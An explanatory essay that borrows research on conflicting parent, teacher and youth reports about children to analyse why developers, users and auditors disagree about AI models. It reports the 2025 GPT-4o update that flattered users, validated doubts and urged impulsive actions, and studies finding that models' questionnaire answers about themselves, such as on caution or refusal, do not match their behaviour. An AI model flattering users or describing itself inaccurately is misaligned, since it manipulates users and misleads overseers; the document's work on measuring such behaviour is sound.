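# Why developers, users and auditors disagree about an AI system's behaviour, and what research on child assessment suggests

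## Who reports on a child, and who reports on a deployed model

Psychologists who assess a child's behaviour usually collect reports from several people: a parent, a teacher and, from about the age of eleven, the child. These reports often conflict. A mother may say that her nine-year-old son argues, shouts and ignores instructions, while his teacher has noticed nothing unusual. One of them may be mistaken, or both may be right because the boy is difficult at home and easy in class. Psychologists have studied such disagreements since the 1950s. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of published studies at more than 400.

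Disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) can take a similar form. In late April 2025, after good test results, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users then complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI agreed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), saying that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, four days after the rollout started.

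The research on children provides terms for describing such disputes and considerable evidence about their causes. Nobody appears to have applied it directly to the people and organisations that report on AI models, so a finding about parents and teachers is at most a hypothesis about developers and users.

### How clinicians assess a child

In research on child assessment, an informant is anyone who reports on the child's behaviour, including a parent, a teacher or the child. Most informants report on standard forms. In one long-established family of forms, the Achenbach System of Empirically Based Assessment (ASEBA), the parent who spends the most time with the child completes the Child Behavior Checklist. *CBCL/6-18*, a summary by the National Child Traumatic Stress Network (NCTSN) in the United States, describes 120 problem items, each of which the parent rates for how true it is of the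 child now or was within the past six months. Teachers and youths complete their own forms, which have corresponding items and the same three-point scale.

Psychologists call such matched forms parallel measures. If a parent and a teacher answered different questions, their scores might differ because of the questions. Matching the items removes most or all of that explanation. The *Manual for the ASEBA Brief Problem Monitor for Ages 6-18 (BPM/6-18)* (Achenbach, McConaughy and colleagues, 2017) describes a short version with 18 shared items on anxiety and low mood, attention, and aggressive or rule-breaking behaviour. The informant marks each item 0 (not true), 1 (somewhat true) or 2 (very true), and the form takes a minute or two. Parents and youths get one extra item, disobedience at home, because a teacher would rarely know about it. The scoring software uses norms for the child's age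 and gender and the type of informant, so it compares a teacher's rating with other teachers' ratings. A standard score above 65, higher than about 93 per cent of children in the norm sample, is a reason for concern.

In *Diverging perspectives on emerging mental health symptoms*, Martinez, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used the same matching on reports about 11,832 American youths. From those 18 items they built scales that made the scores from caregivers, teachers and the youths comparable. Where items could not match exactly, they paired the closest ones, such as a caregiver's report of disobedience at home and a teacher's report of disobedience at school. On inattention, scored from 0 to 12, the youths gave themselves an average of 3.36, while caregivers gave them 2.20 and teachers 2.41.

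The manual by Achenbach and colleagues includes an invented case that shows how a clinician might proceed. Robby, a third-grader, disrupts his class. His teacher's ratings put him well into the clinical range for aggressive and oppositional behaviour. On his parents' forms almost everything is normal, with aggression on the borderline, and they see no need for help outside school. This is an informant discrepancy: De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports*, define the term as inconsistency between two or more informants' reports of a behaviour on parallel measures of it. The school psychologist does not try to establish who is right about Robby in general. She or he sets up a programme of goals and rewards in school, with daily report cards sent home, and has the teacher fill in the short form every Friday for ten weeks.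 The scores start well above 65 and are below it by week eight. (The teacher who helps to run the programme also scores it, which a sceptic would want to know. The parents' forms at the end show some improvement too, though a smaller one on aggression.)

Clinicians gather reports from several people because each informant sees only part of a child's life. *Children's Cognitive Abilities Moderate Parent/Teacher Agreement on Internalizing and Externalizing Psychopathology* (All, Carter and colleagues, 2026) points out that home and school take up most of a child's waking hours. Few adults are present in both. Youths see everything that happens to them, including time with friends, which *Multi-Informant Assessment of Adolescents' Social–Emotional Skills* notes that neither parents nor teachers observe. ASEBA's *Parent-Youth and Parent-Teacher Agreement on Children's Mental Health Problems in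 Many Societies* draws the usual conclusion that no single informant is enough for a comprehensive assessment. The psychologist Andres De Los Reyes goes further in The Carlat Report's interview *Assessing feedback from multiple sources*, advising clinicians to think beforehand about why informants might disagree for clinically relevant reasons, and then to choose people who will reliably do so. A second informant who sees only what the first one sees adds very little.

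### Context, perspective, reliability and validity

Context is the setting in which an informant sees the behaviour, such as the kitchen for a parent or the classroom for a teacher. Perspective is the standpoint from which the informant judges it. A twelve-year-old and her father at the same dinner table share a context, but she knows that she is worried and he sees only that she is quiet. Perspective also includes a person's threshold for considering a behaviour a problem. All and colleagues give the example of a teacher who attributes a pupil's withdrawn behaviour to trouble with schoolwork, thinks it needs no treatment, and so reports fewer symptoms. The teacher can also compare the pupil with a whole class, which most parents cannot do.

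AI evaluators also differ in perspective. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, describes English and French answers to a prompt about disabling copyright enforcement that were similar in content. The English evaluator thought the answer too vague to act on, while the French evaluator thought it detailed enough.

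A parent and a teacher see a child in different contexts and from different perspectives, which makes their disagreements hard to interpret. If they give different scores, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the child behaved differently in front of them or they judged the same behaviour by different standards.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. When teachers filled in the short ASEBA form for 44 pupils and did so again about 16 days later, their two sets of attention scores correlated at .93, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lowest such figure in the manual, for youths rating their own attention, was .77. Validity is whether the scores measure what their makers intend. Achenbach and colleagues checked this by comparing children who had been referred to mental health services with similar children who had not. Referral accounted for 39 per cent of the variation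 in parents' total problem scores, 29 per cent in teachers' and 17 per cent in youths' own. Parents often decide whether a child is referred, which favours their ratings on this test, so the higher figure is not enough to conclude that they are the best judges.

De Los Reyes and colleagues cite an older distinction between reliability and validity, from a 1959 paper by Campbell and Fiske. Reliability is agreement between two measures of a trait that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two that are as different as possible. On this definition, the weak agreement between parents and teachers counts against their reports, a conclusion that much of the later research disputes.

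### What the developer sees

Developer evaluation covers the tests and monitoring that a company runs on its own model. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode gives an unusually full list of what this involved in 2025. The company began with offline evaluations, running the new model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Staff with long experience in designing model behaviour also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used tests for hallucination (confident invention) and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It then gave the new model to a fraction of users in a small A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,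 their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. After release, it monitored early usage and user feedback.

The developer records its many observations as scores, aggregate statistics and testers' impressions. Its blind spot is behaviour it has written no test for. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no sycophancy test. The A/B figures looked positive because the people who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called that decision wrong. OpenAI was hardly a single informant, since its staff's impressions conflicted with its metrics before any member of the public had complained.

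A developer could try to fill the gap by having another model predict what users will dislike. *UXBench* (2026) tested 26 models on whether they could tell if an interaction had drawn good or bad feedback from the user. All 26 leaned heavily towards "good". DeepSeek V3, the most accurate of them on the good interactions, recognised only 11.6 per cent of the bad ones.

Another limit is that many standard tests examine a model without its harness, the software that surrounds it in a product such as ChatGPT. The harness includes standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), memory of earlier chats, tools and settings. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) supports the claim in its title by rating eleven public benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each of eight dimensions. TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and IFEval, a test of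 following instructions, got zero on all eight. The best two benchmarks reached a total of 8. These ratings depend on the paper's choice of dimensions, but a good benchmark score for a bare model clearly doesn't establish how the finished product behaves.

### What users see

User reports include any account of a model's behaviour that comes from the people who use it. Some are deliberate judgements, such as a thumbs-down, a vote between two answers or an angry forum post. Others are conversations that the company has logged but the user hasn't judged, so somebody else has to read them and decide whether they went well.

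Users see the whole product, including the harness, on tasks that matter to them, sometimes over weeks. They notice things that testers seldom score. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted users' complaints about AI models that work with speech. Outright failure to carry out the task accounted for 23.7 per cent of complaints, but complaints about the quality of the conversation outnumbered those about technical failures. One user found the information useful but lost attention because even simple questions got overlong replies. The study's benchmarks did not capture this kind of complaint well, although their combined score correlated at 0.851 with users' overall satisfaction.

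Users see almost nothing of a model beyond its answers to them. They do not know which version answered, what the system prompt contained, or how the model treated anyone else. They also cannot easily tell a change in the model from a change in themselves. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people compare the answers of two anonymous models and may reject both. It follows pairs of models that stayed the same over time. Across 716,620 votes on English prompts, the share of "both are bad" verdicts averaged 17.2 per cent and rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. Someone who treated these votes as a record of the models' quality would wrongly conclude that the models had got worse. Changes to the voting page do not seem to explain the rise, since most made little difference and the few clear jumps were downward.

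Flattery is also hard to detect from user reports, because a user who enjoys it will say that all is well. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its April update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of its training signals, and the company believes this probably made the sycophancy worse.

### What outside auditors see

A third-party audit is an assessment by an organisation that is neither the model's developer nor one of its ordinary users. What the auditor can observe depends mainly on how it accesses the model.

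An auditor can open an account and use the public product. This shows the model as customers encounter it, including its harness, but gives the auditor no more access to the company's records than a customer has. Access through the programming interface, which lets software send prompts to the model directly, allows thousands of trials under controlled settings, but the tests are less realistic. An auditor who tested GPT-4o this way, without ChatGPT's memory feature, would have missed any effect of that feature, and OpenAI found cases in which it made the sycophancy worse. Inside the company, an auditor may be able to read logs, question staff and test versions that are never released to the public, as far as the company permits, and the terms of that permission strongly affect the value of the findings. OpenAI's list of checks includes a limited form of outside scrutiny called external red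 teaming, in which people from outside the company probe an advanced model for harmful behaviour before launch.

Auditors usually record their work as test results, sample conversations and a written report on one version of a model. Such a report goes out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT.

The roles of auditor and user also overlap more than the definitions suggest. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for download, ordinary users do an auditor's job when they rerun the developers' own tests, because they are checking whether the measurements are reliable. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found twelve discussions of benchmarks among its comparisons of models, and in about half of them people had trouble reproducing the published results. One user got 66.64 where the developer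 had reported 68.4. Twelve discussions is a tiny sample, though, and people who reproduce the results without trouble have little reason to post.

### Why none of them is the parent or the teacher

Developers and users are a poor match for parents and teachers, although a developer, like a parent, has known the model longest and would like to hear good things about it. A parent reports on ordinary life at home, whereas an offline evaluation is closer to an examination. A parent's form also contains none of the teacher's ratings, but OpenAI's favourable view of its update rested partly on ratings from users in its A/B test, so the developer's report was not independent of the users'. None of the three AI informants is equivalent to the youth who fills in a form about herself.

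The lack of parallel measures is a more serious obstacle. A benchmark score, a thumbs-down and an audit report have no items or scale in common. A conflict between them does not yet count as an informant discrepancy under the strict definition of De Los Reyes and colleagues, because the parties may have been answering different questions. This was partly true in the GPT-4o case, because the developer had no launch test for the behaviour users complained about.

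Robby is the same boy at home and at school, but two people who disagree about a model may have used different products under one name. "GPT-4o" changed between Thursday and Saturday as an update reached all users. Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the sycophancy by changing the system prompt, before it had replaced the model.

For these reasons, each idea from the child research needs its own supporting evidence from AI models. In one respect, this evidence should be easier to get than evidence about children. No psychologist can send the same child into the same classroom a thousand times, or change only the teacher, but a tester with the right access to a model can do something close to both.

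## How closely informants agree

Psychologists usually express agreement between informants as a cross-informant correlation. They pair each parent's score with the teacher's score for the same child and calculate how closely the two rise and fall together across many children. The result lies between -1 and 1, and 0 means that the parents' scores don't help predict the teachers'. A correlation describes a group, so it cannot be calculated for Robby's parents and teacher from Robby's scores alone, or for OpenAI and its users from a single bad update. A correlation about AI models requires many models, each scored by every informant.

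### What the reviews of child studies found

In 1987 Achenbach, McConaughy and Howell pooled 119 studies in a meta-analysis that psychologists still treat as the starting point. Ratings by informants of the same kind who saw a child in similar situations, such as two parents, had an average correlation of .60. The average was .28 for informants of different kinds, such as a parent and a teacher, and .22 between children's own reports and other people's. *The validity, reliability and normative scores*, a study of a questionnaire in China, quotes the 1987 averages for particular pairs as .27 for parents and teachers, .25 for parents and children, and .20 for teachers and children.

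If teachers' and parents' scores correlate at .28 and follow a bell curve, about 59 per cent of the children whom teachers place in the upper half for problems will also be in the upper half on their parents' forms. Chance alone would put 50 per cent there. For two parents whose scores correlate at .60, the figure is about 70 per cent.

De Los Reyes led a second meta-analysis in 2015, covering 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. The mean was again .28, with .25 for internalising problems, such as anxiety and low mood, and .30 for externalising problems, such as aggression. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, call this the exact same estimate as the 1987 one. The match is partly luck, since the older .28 leaves out pairs such as two parents and the newer one is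 an average over all pairs. Still, the two sets of studies clearly found similar levels of agreement, and De Los Reyes and colleagues cite a further meta-analysis that found low to moderate agreement in more than 30 countries. They also report that in trials of psychological therapies for young people, the measured benefit ranges from about 0.3 standard deviations (small) to more than 0.8 (large), depending on who fills in the outcome form.

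The most recent review, *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (Giannakopoulos and Prassou, 2026), is more cautious and covers only attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in people aged 10 to 19. It found 30 usable reports, but only seven studies had comparable correlations between caregivers and adolescents, and only four had them for caregivers and teachers. Caregivers' and adolescents' ratings correlated at .33 for inattention and .32 for hyperactivity and impulsivity. The correlations between caregivers and teachers were .29 and .27.

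These averages are similar to the older ones, but the individual studies differ widely. For caregivers' and adolescents' reports of hyperactivity, the prediction interval (the range in which another comparable study would probably fall) runs from -.28 to .74. A clinic that expects a correlation of about .3 among its own patients could easily find no correlation, or one twice as large. For caregivers and teachers, both confidence intervals include zero, so even the average correlation may be zero.

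Giannakopoulos and Prassou also had serious concerns about the methods of 12 of the 30 reports. Some studies did not report whether the informants had answered independently, and in others the same interviewer had access to both accounts. Without the weakest reports, the correlation between caregivers and adolescents on inattention fell from .33 to .24. One would expect a fall if some informants had influenced each other, but the excluded studies also differed from the rest in other ways.

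### What raises and lowers agreement

The 1987 review found closer agreement when the informants saw the child in the same setting, when the child was young, and when the behaviour was visible, according to *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research* (De Los Reyes, 2013).

The evidence is strongest for an effect of setting, or at least of which kinds of informants are paired. ASEBA's *Multiple Facets of Cross-Informant Agreement* describes an analysis of 12,059 pairs of reports in which the correlations depended more on who the two informants were than on the type of problem or the age group. Two teachers of the same adolescent tend to agree fairly well. In one study in the ADHD review, agreement between mathematics and English teachers was .57 to .71 on a statistic related to correlation that also requires the scores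 to match in level. Another study of teacher pairs found only about .35 to .51, so teachers at the same school do not always agree closely.

The visibility of a problem improves agreement less consistently. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* (Pedersen, Jozefiak and colleagues, 2021) compared parents' and teachers' ratings on the short ASEBA forms for Norwegian children aged 8 to 12 who had reported raised levels of anxiety or low mood. Across 596 parent-teacher pairs, the ratings correlated at .45 on attention and .39 on externalising problems, but only .29 on internalising problems, which children can hide more easily. Among adolescents with possible ADHD, however, informants agreed no better on hyperactivity than on inattention, although hyperactivity is surely easier to notice. The clearest case is substance use in adults. In ASEBA's *Multiple Informants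 Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology*, people's own reports and those of others who knew them correlated at .68 on substance use, compared with about .43 on internalising and .44 on externalising problems when the forms matched.

The evidence on age is the most mixed. In the Chinese study, parents and teachers agreed more about children aged 3 to 10 than about those aged 11 to 17. One of the ADHD studies also found that mothers agreed more with their children in childhood than with the same children in adolescence, but another found no clear difference between the two age groups.

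Informants sometimes agree very closely. In *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a 2026 study of children born with fused forearm bones, parents' and children's reports correlated at .80 for total symptoms and .84 for anxiety. The paper warns that this agreement doesn't prove the reports were accurate. The sample was small and its symptom scores ranged widely, which can inflate a correlation, and something in the family, such as the parents' own distress, could have influenced both reports.

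### Agreement in rank and agreement in level

Two informants' scores can correlate highly even when the scores themselves are far apart. Suppose a father scores four children 1, 2, 3 and 4 for behaviour problems, and their teacher scores them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The scores correlate perfectly, at 1, because both informants put the children in the same order with the same spacing, but the teacher's score is 4 points higher for every child. A clinic that offers help from a score of 5 upwards would offer it to all four children if it used the teacher's scores, but to none if it used the father's.

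Real data show the same separation. ASEBA reports comparisons of parents' and youths' forms for 27,861 young people in 25 societies. In every society, youths reported more problems on average than their parents reported about them, but the two sets of scores correlated at .45. This is well above the .25 in the 1987 review, perhaps because the researchers used only items that were on both forms.

The researchers averaged each item over all the parents and over all the youths in a society. The two lists of averages correlated at .85, so both groups found the same problems common and the same problems rare. Within individual families, the corresponding correlation was only .33. A general tendency for youths to tick worries and parents to tick disobedience therefore seems unlikely to explain why they disagree about a particular youth.

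Diagnosis complicates agreement further because it turns a score into a yes or no, so a small difference in scores near the threshold can change the classification. Researchers measure agreement of this kind with kappa, which is 0 when two informants agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In one study in the ADHD review, kappa between caregivers and adolescents was .16, and it fell to .08 when the diagnosis also required that the symptoms impair the young person's life. ASEBA found that informants conflicted much more often over which children were in the clinical range, where disagreement tends to do the most harm, than over which were in the normal range.

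A buyer choosing the best of several AI models needs agreement in rank, while a regulator who wants harmful answers to stay below a fixed rate needs agreement in level. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured both in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven AI systems, once through the programming interface (API) that most evaluators use and once through the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini website. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

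The ranking of the systems could also differ between the API and the websites, more on some benchmarks than on others. But seven systems are a small sample, and when nearly all of them score close to the maximum on a test, tiny differences decide the ranking. The companies also don't disclose which version of a model answers on the website, so some comparisons may have been between different versions.

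### How much unreliability explains

Two informants can disagree because their questionnaires are noisy. If a mother would give different answers a week later, her scores cannot correlate strongly with anyone else's. The standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With both reliabilities at .8, which is ordinary for a good questionnaire, a correlation of .28 becomes .28 / √(.8 × .8), or .35. Noise could account for all of the disagreement only if both reliabilities were as low as .28, which is too low for a published questionnaire.

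In the Norwegian data, the internalising scale had a reliability of .76 on the parents' form and .82 on the teachers' form, and the two correlated at .29. Correcting for unreliability raises this correlation to about .37. On attention, where agreement was best, the correction raises the correlation from .45 to about .53. These reliabilities measure how consistent the answers on a form are with one another, which is not quite the same as whether a parent would repeat her answers a fortnight later. However, the retest figures in the ASEBA manual are similar or higher.

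When two informants are reliable, low agreement between them makes the difference between their scores easier to measure. If both sets of scores have the same spread, the reliability of the difference is the average reliability minus the correlation, divided by one minus the correlation. With reliabilities of .8, this gives .72 for a correlation of .28, but only .50 for a correlation of .60. However, a parent who always exaggerates also produces a reliable difference. De Los Reyes distinguishes random error from error that varies with the informant's mood and from systematic error, and the correction above does not help when an informant is consistently wrong.

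In AI evaluation, apparent disagreement is sometimes mostly noise. *SlopBench* (2026) compared an automatic score for repetitive AI writing, or "slop", with ratings based on a crowd's votes between pairs of texts. Across 18 models the two correlated at -.115, with a confidence interval from -.55 to .37. The crowd's ratings contained very little information. A simulation in which all 18 models had the same level of slop produced ratings almost as spread out as the real ones. The correlation is therefore no evidence either way about whether the crowd and the automatic score measure the same thing.

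### People, AI judges and a model's answers about itself

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, comes close to the kind of study that psychologists run on children. The subjects were 25 models from 17 developers. For the self-reports, Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about tendencies specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put every item to every model 30 times, each time in a new conversation. An analysis of which answers rose and fell together produced five traits:

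- responsiveness: adapting to the request and engaging with it
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution and refusal
- boldness: original and opinionated answers
- verbosity: preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers

Contreras then sampled the models' behaviour by giving each one 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five traits. Three AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade other models' output, rated all 2,500, though none rated a model from its own developer.

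The people's scores and the AI judges' scores correlated at .51 on average, from .25 for deference to .63 for guardedness. That this is higher than the .28 for parents and teachers is not evidence that observers of AI agree better, because the people and the AI judges worked from the same pool of answers with the same rating statements. They were more like two parents who see a child in the same home, for whom the figure is .60. Noise also lowers the correlation far more here than it does for parents and teachers. The human scores had reliabilities of only .31 to .62, and correcting for this alone would raise the average from .51 to roughly .77.

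The self-reports hardly agreed with the human ratings, with an average correlation of .09 and a confidence interval from -.07 to .18. After correction for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits were still between -.18 and .26. The correlation was slightly negative for guardedness, the trait that people rated most consistently. Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire answers put it almost two standard deviations below the average model for guardedness, while the human ratings put it slightly above average. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks, with reliabilities of .93 or more, so a model can evidently describe itself consistently without behaving that way.

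Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-reports and human ratings of it correlated at .40, or about .71 after correction. But the interval for the .40 includes zero, and the models' scores for their own verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words they produced. If the self-reports reflect anything, it is how padded an answer seems to a reader. This makes verbosity a weak parallel to substance use in adults, a concrete behaviour on which self-reports do well.

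On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated much more strongly with the AI judges' ratings (.53) than with the human ratings (.18), although the judges and the people agreed with each other (.59). If one underlying quality had driven all three sets of scores, the self-reports and the human ratings should have correlated at about .31 or higher, the product of the other two correlations. They didn't, but with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. The difference between .53 and .18 was only narrowly significant (p = .04), with no correction for the number of comparisons, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. It still matters in practice, because a developer who checked this trait's self-reports only against AI judges would have concluded that they worked.

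*MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for conversations about mental health, also found that its AI judges' ratings generally correlated more strongly with one another than with human ratings. The paper suggests that the judges may pick up something that people miss. They may equally share a bias, and the correlations cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, describe an ingenious experiment that is difficult to interpret. They borrowed informant reports from psychology and used AI agents as the informants. The subjects were 100 copies of GPT-4o, each instructed to play a person with set levels of five personality traits. Each subject talked with 15 observers, also copies of GPT-4o, playing relatives, friends or colleagues. After five scenarios together, each observer filled in a 50-item questionnaire about the subject, and the subject filled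 it in about itself.

The subjects' self-reports matched their assigned personalities almost perfectly, with correlations above .9 on every trait. The observers' reports matched them less closely, with correlations of .84 on extraversion and .55 on openness, for instance. But the observers' reports agreed better than the self-reports with a small set of human ratings of the same conversations on most traits. On agreeableness, the observers' reports correlated with the human ratings at .85 and the self-reports at .63. On openness, the correlations were .48 for the observers' reports and -.25 for the self-reports. Huang and Hadfi conclude that the self-reports reflected the instructions in the prompt rather than the subjects' conduct, which seems right. They also found that averaging the reports of five to seven observers gave most of the benefit of averaging.

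However, the observers were hardly independent. A "cousin" and a "colleague" may have had different conversations with the subject, but both are GPT-4o and share the same habits of judgement. Adding more copies cannot correct an error that all of them make.

Psychologists keep the child's own report even though it agrees poorly with everyone else's. In one of the ADHD studies, youths and teachers correlated below .18 on every symptom scale, so a correlation of .09 does not by itself disqualify a model's self-report. The child's report is worth having because children have access to worries, effort and distraction that adults cannot see. Nobody has shown that a model's questionnaire answers carry similar private information about its behaviour, and the results so far suggest they don't. The self-reports in Contreras's study agreed poorly with simple counts as well as with human ratings. Self-reported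 responsiveness, for example, had almost no relation to how much formatting a model used. Even within the self-reports, items that asked directly about a tendency and items that described a scenario and offered four responses ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of -.07.

For now, a model's self-report should not have the role in an assessment that a child's has. Its answers about itself are one more sample of its output, so an evaluator who wants to know how cautious a model is should look at how it handles risky requests. This conclusion applies to questionnaires about general tendencies, given to models available in early 2026. It may not hold for other kinds of questions about the model itself.

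### Why users are not one informant

A mother's report on her child comes from one person filling in one form, whereas an AI system may have hundreds of millions of users. These users disagree among themselves at least as much as they disagree with a developer, so any single score from users depends on how many were surveyed and which ones.

Korn and Welty (2026), researchers at Google, studied how many raters each benchmark item needs in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They built a simulator from real collections of human judgements, including 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They used it to compare designs with many items and few raters per item against designs with few items and many raters, for a given budget, and tested how reliably each could tell a better model from a worse one.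 Most AI benchmarks use between one and five raters per item, which they found is often too few. Evaluators often need more than ten.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model matches the majority view does better to add items, while one who wants to capture the range of opinion needs more raters. If six people in ten call one comment toxic and all ten call another toxic, a majority vote gives both comments the same label and hides the four dissenting judgements. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 judgements in total can be enough, which may be affordable for evaluators with smaller budgets than Google's.

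Averaging also changes what a correlation means. If the ratings of any two users correlate at only .2, the average of ten users' ratings has a reliability of about .71. The average may then agree well with a developer's benchmark even though hardly any individual user does. A parent's form has no such advantage, so a correlation that uses averaged user scores is not comparable with the .28 from child research. (How best to combine conflicting scores is a separate problem.)

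Which users answer can matter as much as how many. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected star ratings from users of OpenHands, an AI agent that writes software. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, but users rated only about 5 per cent of the interactions. Users sent noticeably more messages in rated sessions than in unrated ones, though the two groups of sessions looked alike on most other features. The average rating was just over 4 stars out of 5. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding groups of tasks.

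### How well benchmarks agree with users

Two models are too few to measure a correlation, and studies with more models give very mixed results. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models' benchmark scores with their ranking in an arena, where people vote between competing models' answers in Basque. The average score on Basque benchmarks correlated with the arena ranking at more than .80. Agreement was especially strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Spanish benchmarks on average showed no correlation with the same votes. Test scores can therefore agree very well with users' judgments when the test covers what the users are doing, much as parents and youths agree more when they answer matched items.

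Asking the same questions may still not produce agreement if the user changes the task. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people work through 396 questions from a standard benchmark in conversation with one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were with its help. People may leave out parts of a question that a benchmark would give the model in full.

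No published study appears to correlate the scores of developers, users and outside auditors on the same set of models. Even the comparison between benchmarks and users is incomplete. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, leaves to future work whether changes in arena ratings correlate with changes in satisfaction. Nobody can therefore say whether developers, users and auditors agree more or less closely than parents, teachers and children do.

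Such a study would have few subjects. The comparison of parents and youths covered 27,861 young people, but only a few dozen AI models are important enough for a developer, an auditor and many users to have assessed them. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .28 would have a confidence interval from about -.13 to .61, which includes both no agreement and the level of agreement between two parents. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of .40 with reasonable certainty. Even 50 models would provide less information than 50 children, because models from one developer share training data and methods, as if most of the children in a sample were siblings.

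## When a disagreement is information and when it is error

Robby's teacher rated him well into the clinical range for aggression, and his parents did not. A psychologist can treat this gap as information about Robby, who may behave worse at school, or as error in the forms or by the people who filled them in. De Los Reyes and colleagues observed in 2013 that researchers have tended to justify collecting several reports by saying that each informant sees something different, but then choose statistical methods that treat everything the informants do not share as measurement error. In a treatment trial, for instance, parents, teachers and clinicians may all rate the children's progress, but the researchers name one of these ratings in advance as the main outcome.

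The 2013 article proposes the Operations Triad Model, a framework under which researchers must test whether a disagreement is error before treating it as error.

### Three ways to read the same reports

A researcher using converging operations, an idea from a 1956 paper on experiments in perception, treats agreement between informants as support for one conclusion. In Robby's case, she would predict that his parents and his teacher will both report aggression. She also has to say beforehand how much agreement is enough. One rule for treatment trials sets the threshold at 80 per cent, so a trial with ten outcome measures would need to show a benefit on eight.

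Under diverging operations, she treats the discrepancy as real information about the child. She predicts that Robby's behaviour differs between home and school, and that the reports differ in the same direction. This interpretation must pass three tests. The reports must be reliable and valid, for example with an internal consistency of at least .70 and a clear correlation with a third person's report of something related. The informants must have used parallel measures, so that differences in method cannot explain the gap. The discrepancy must also relate to further evidence about the behaviour.

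Under compensating operations, she reads the discrepancy as a measurement fault. This reading also predicts that she should be able to find the fault, such as an unreliable form, a report unrelated to anything it should be related to, or two forms that asked different things. If she finds it, she may discard the bad report or use a method that keeps only what the informants share.

The researcher must decide whether she expects agreement or a meaningful difference before she collects the data, because almost any gap is easy to explain afterwards. If the teacher's score is higher, she can say that the classroom makes demands Robby cannot meet. If the parents' score is higher, she can say that he holds himself together at school but not at home. If she would accept either explanation, she has not made a prediction. A researcher who expected agreement and did not find it may look for faults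 in the measurement, but she needs a new study before she can claim that the difference was meaningful.

De Los Reyes, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Operations Triad Model and Youth Mental Health Assessments* that the same complaint applies to researchers who predict agreement, fail to find it and blame biased informants. Unless these researchers test for the bias, they too are explaining away a failed prediction after the fact.

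The two papers differ on what to conclude when no test finds a meaningful explanation for a disagreement. The 2013 paper defined compensating operations to include cases in which the evidence "fails to indicate meaningful mechanisms", which comes close to treating a discrepancy as error until someone proves otherwise. The 2023 paper treats such a result as inconclusive and recommends a follow-up study. The 2023 rule is better because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

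Few studies complete all the steps. Dubiel, Cohen and Anders (2024), in *German Parents and Educators of Two to Four-Year-Old Children as Informants*, applied the framework to questionnaires from 241 parents and 157 nursery educators, whose scores correlated at .35 to .53 across scales. They concluded that the two groups differed for meaningful reasons on hyperactivity, problems with peers and helpful behaviour, while differences of method might explain the gaps on emotional symptoms and conduct problems. These conclusions are plausible guesses, because the analysis used only the two questionnaires and had no outside criterion, meaning evidence that comes from none of the disputing informants.

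### The argument in premises

The case for keeping discrepancies has four premises, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Children behave differently in different settings. This would be false of aggression, say, if independent observers watched the same children at home and at school and found no consistent difference.
2. Informants see different settings. This would be false if the parent and the teacher had watched the same situations, or if the parent was mostly repeating what the teacher had told her.
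3. Each informant reports reliably. This would be false if informants gave very different answers a fortnight later.
4. The pattern of disagreement predicts something outside the reports. This would be false if the pattern added nothing to a prediction that already used each report separately.

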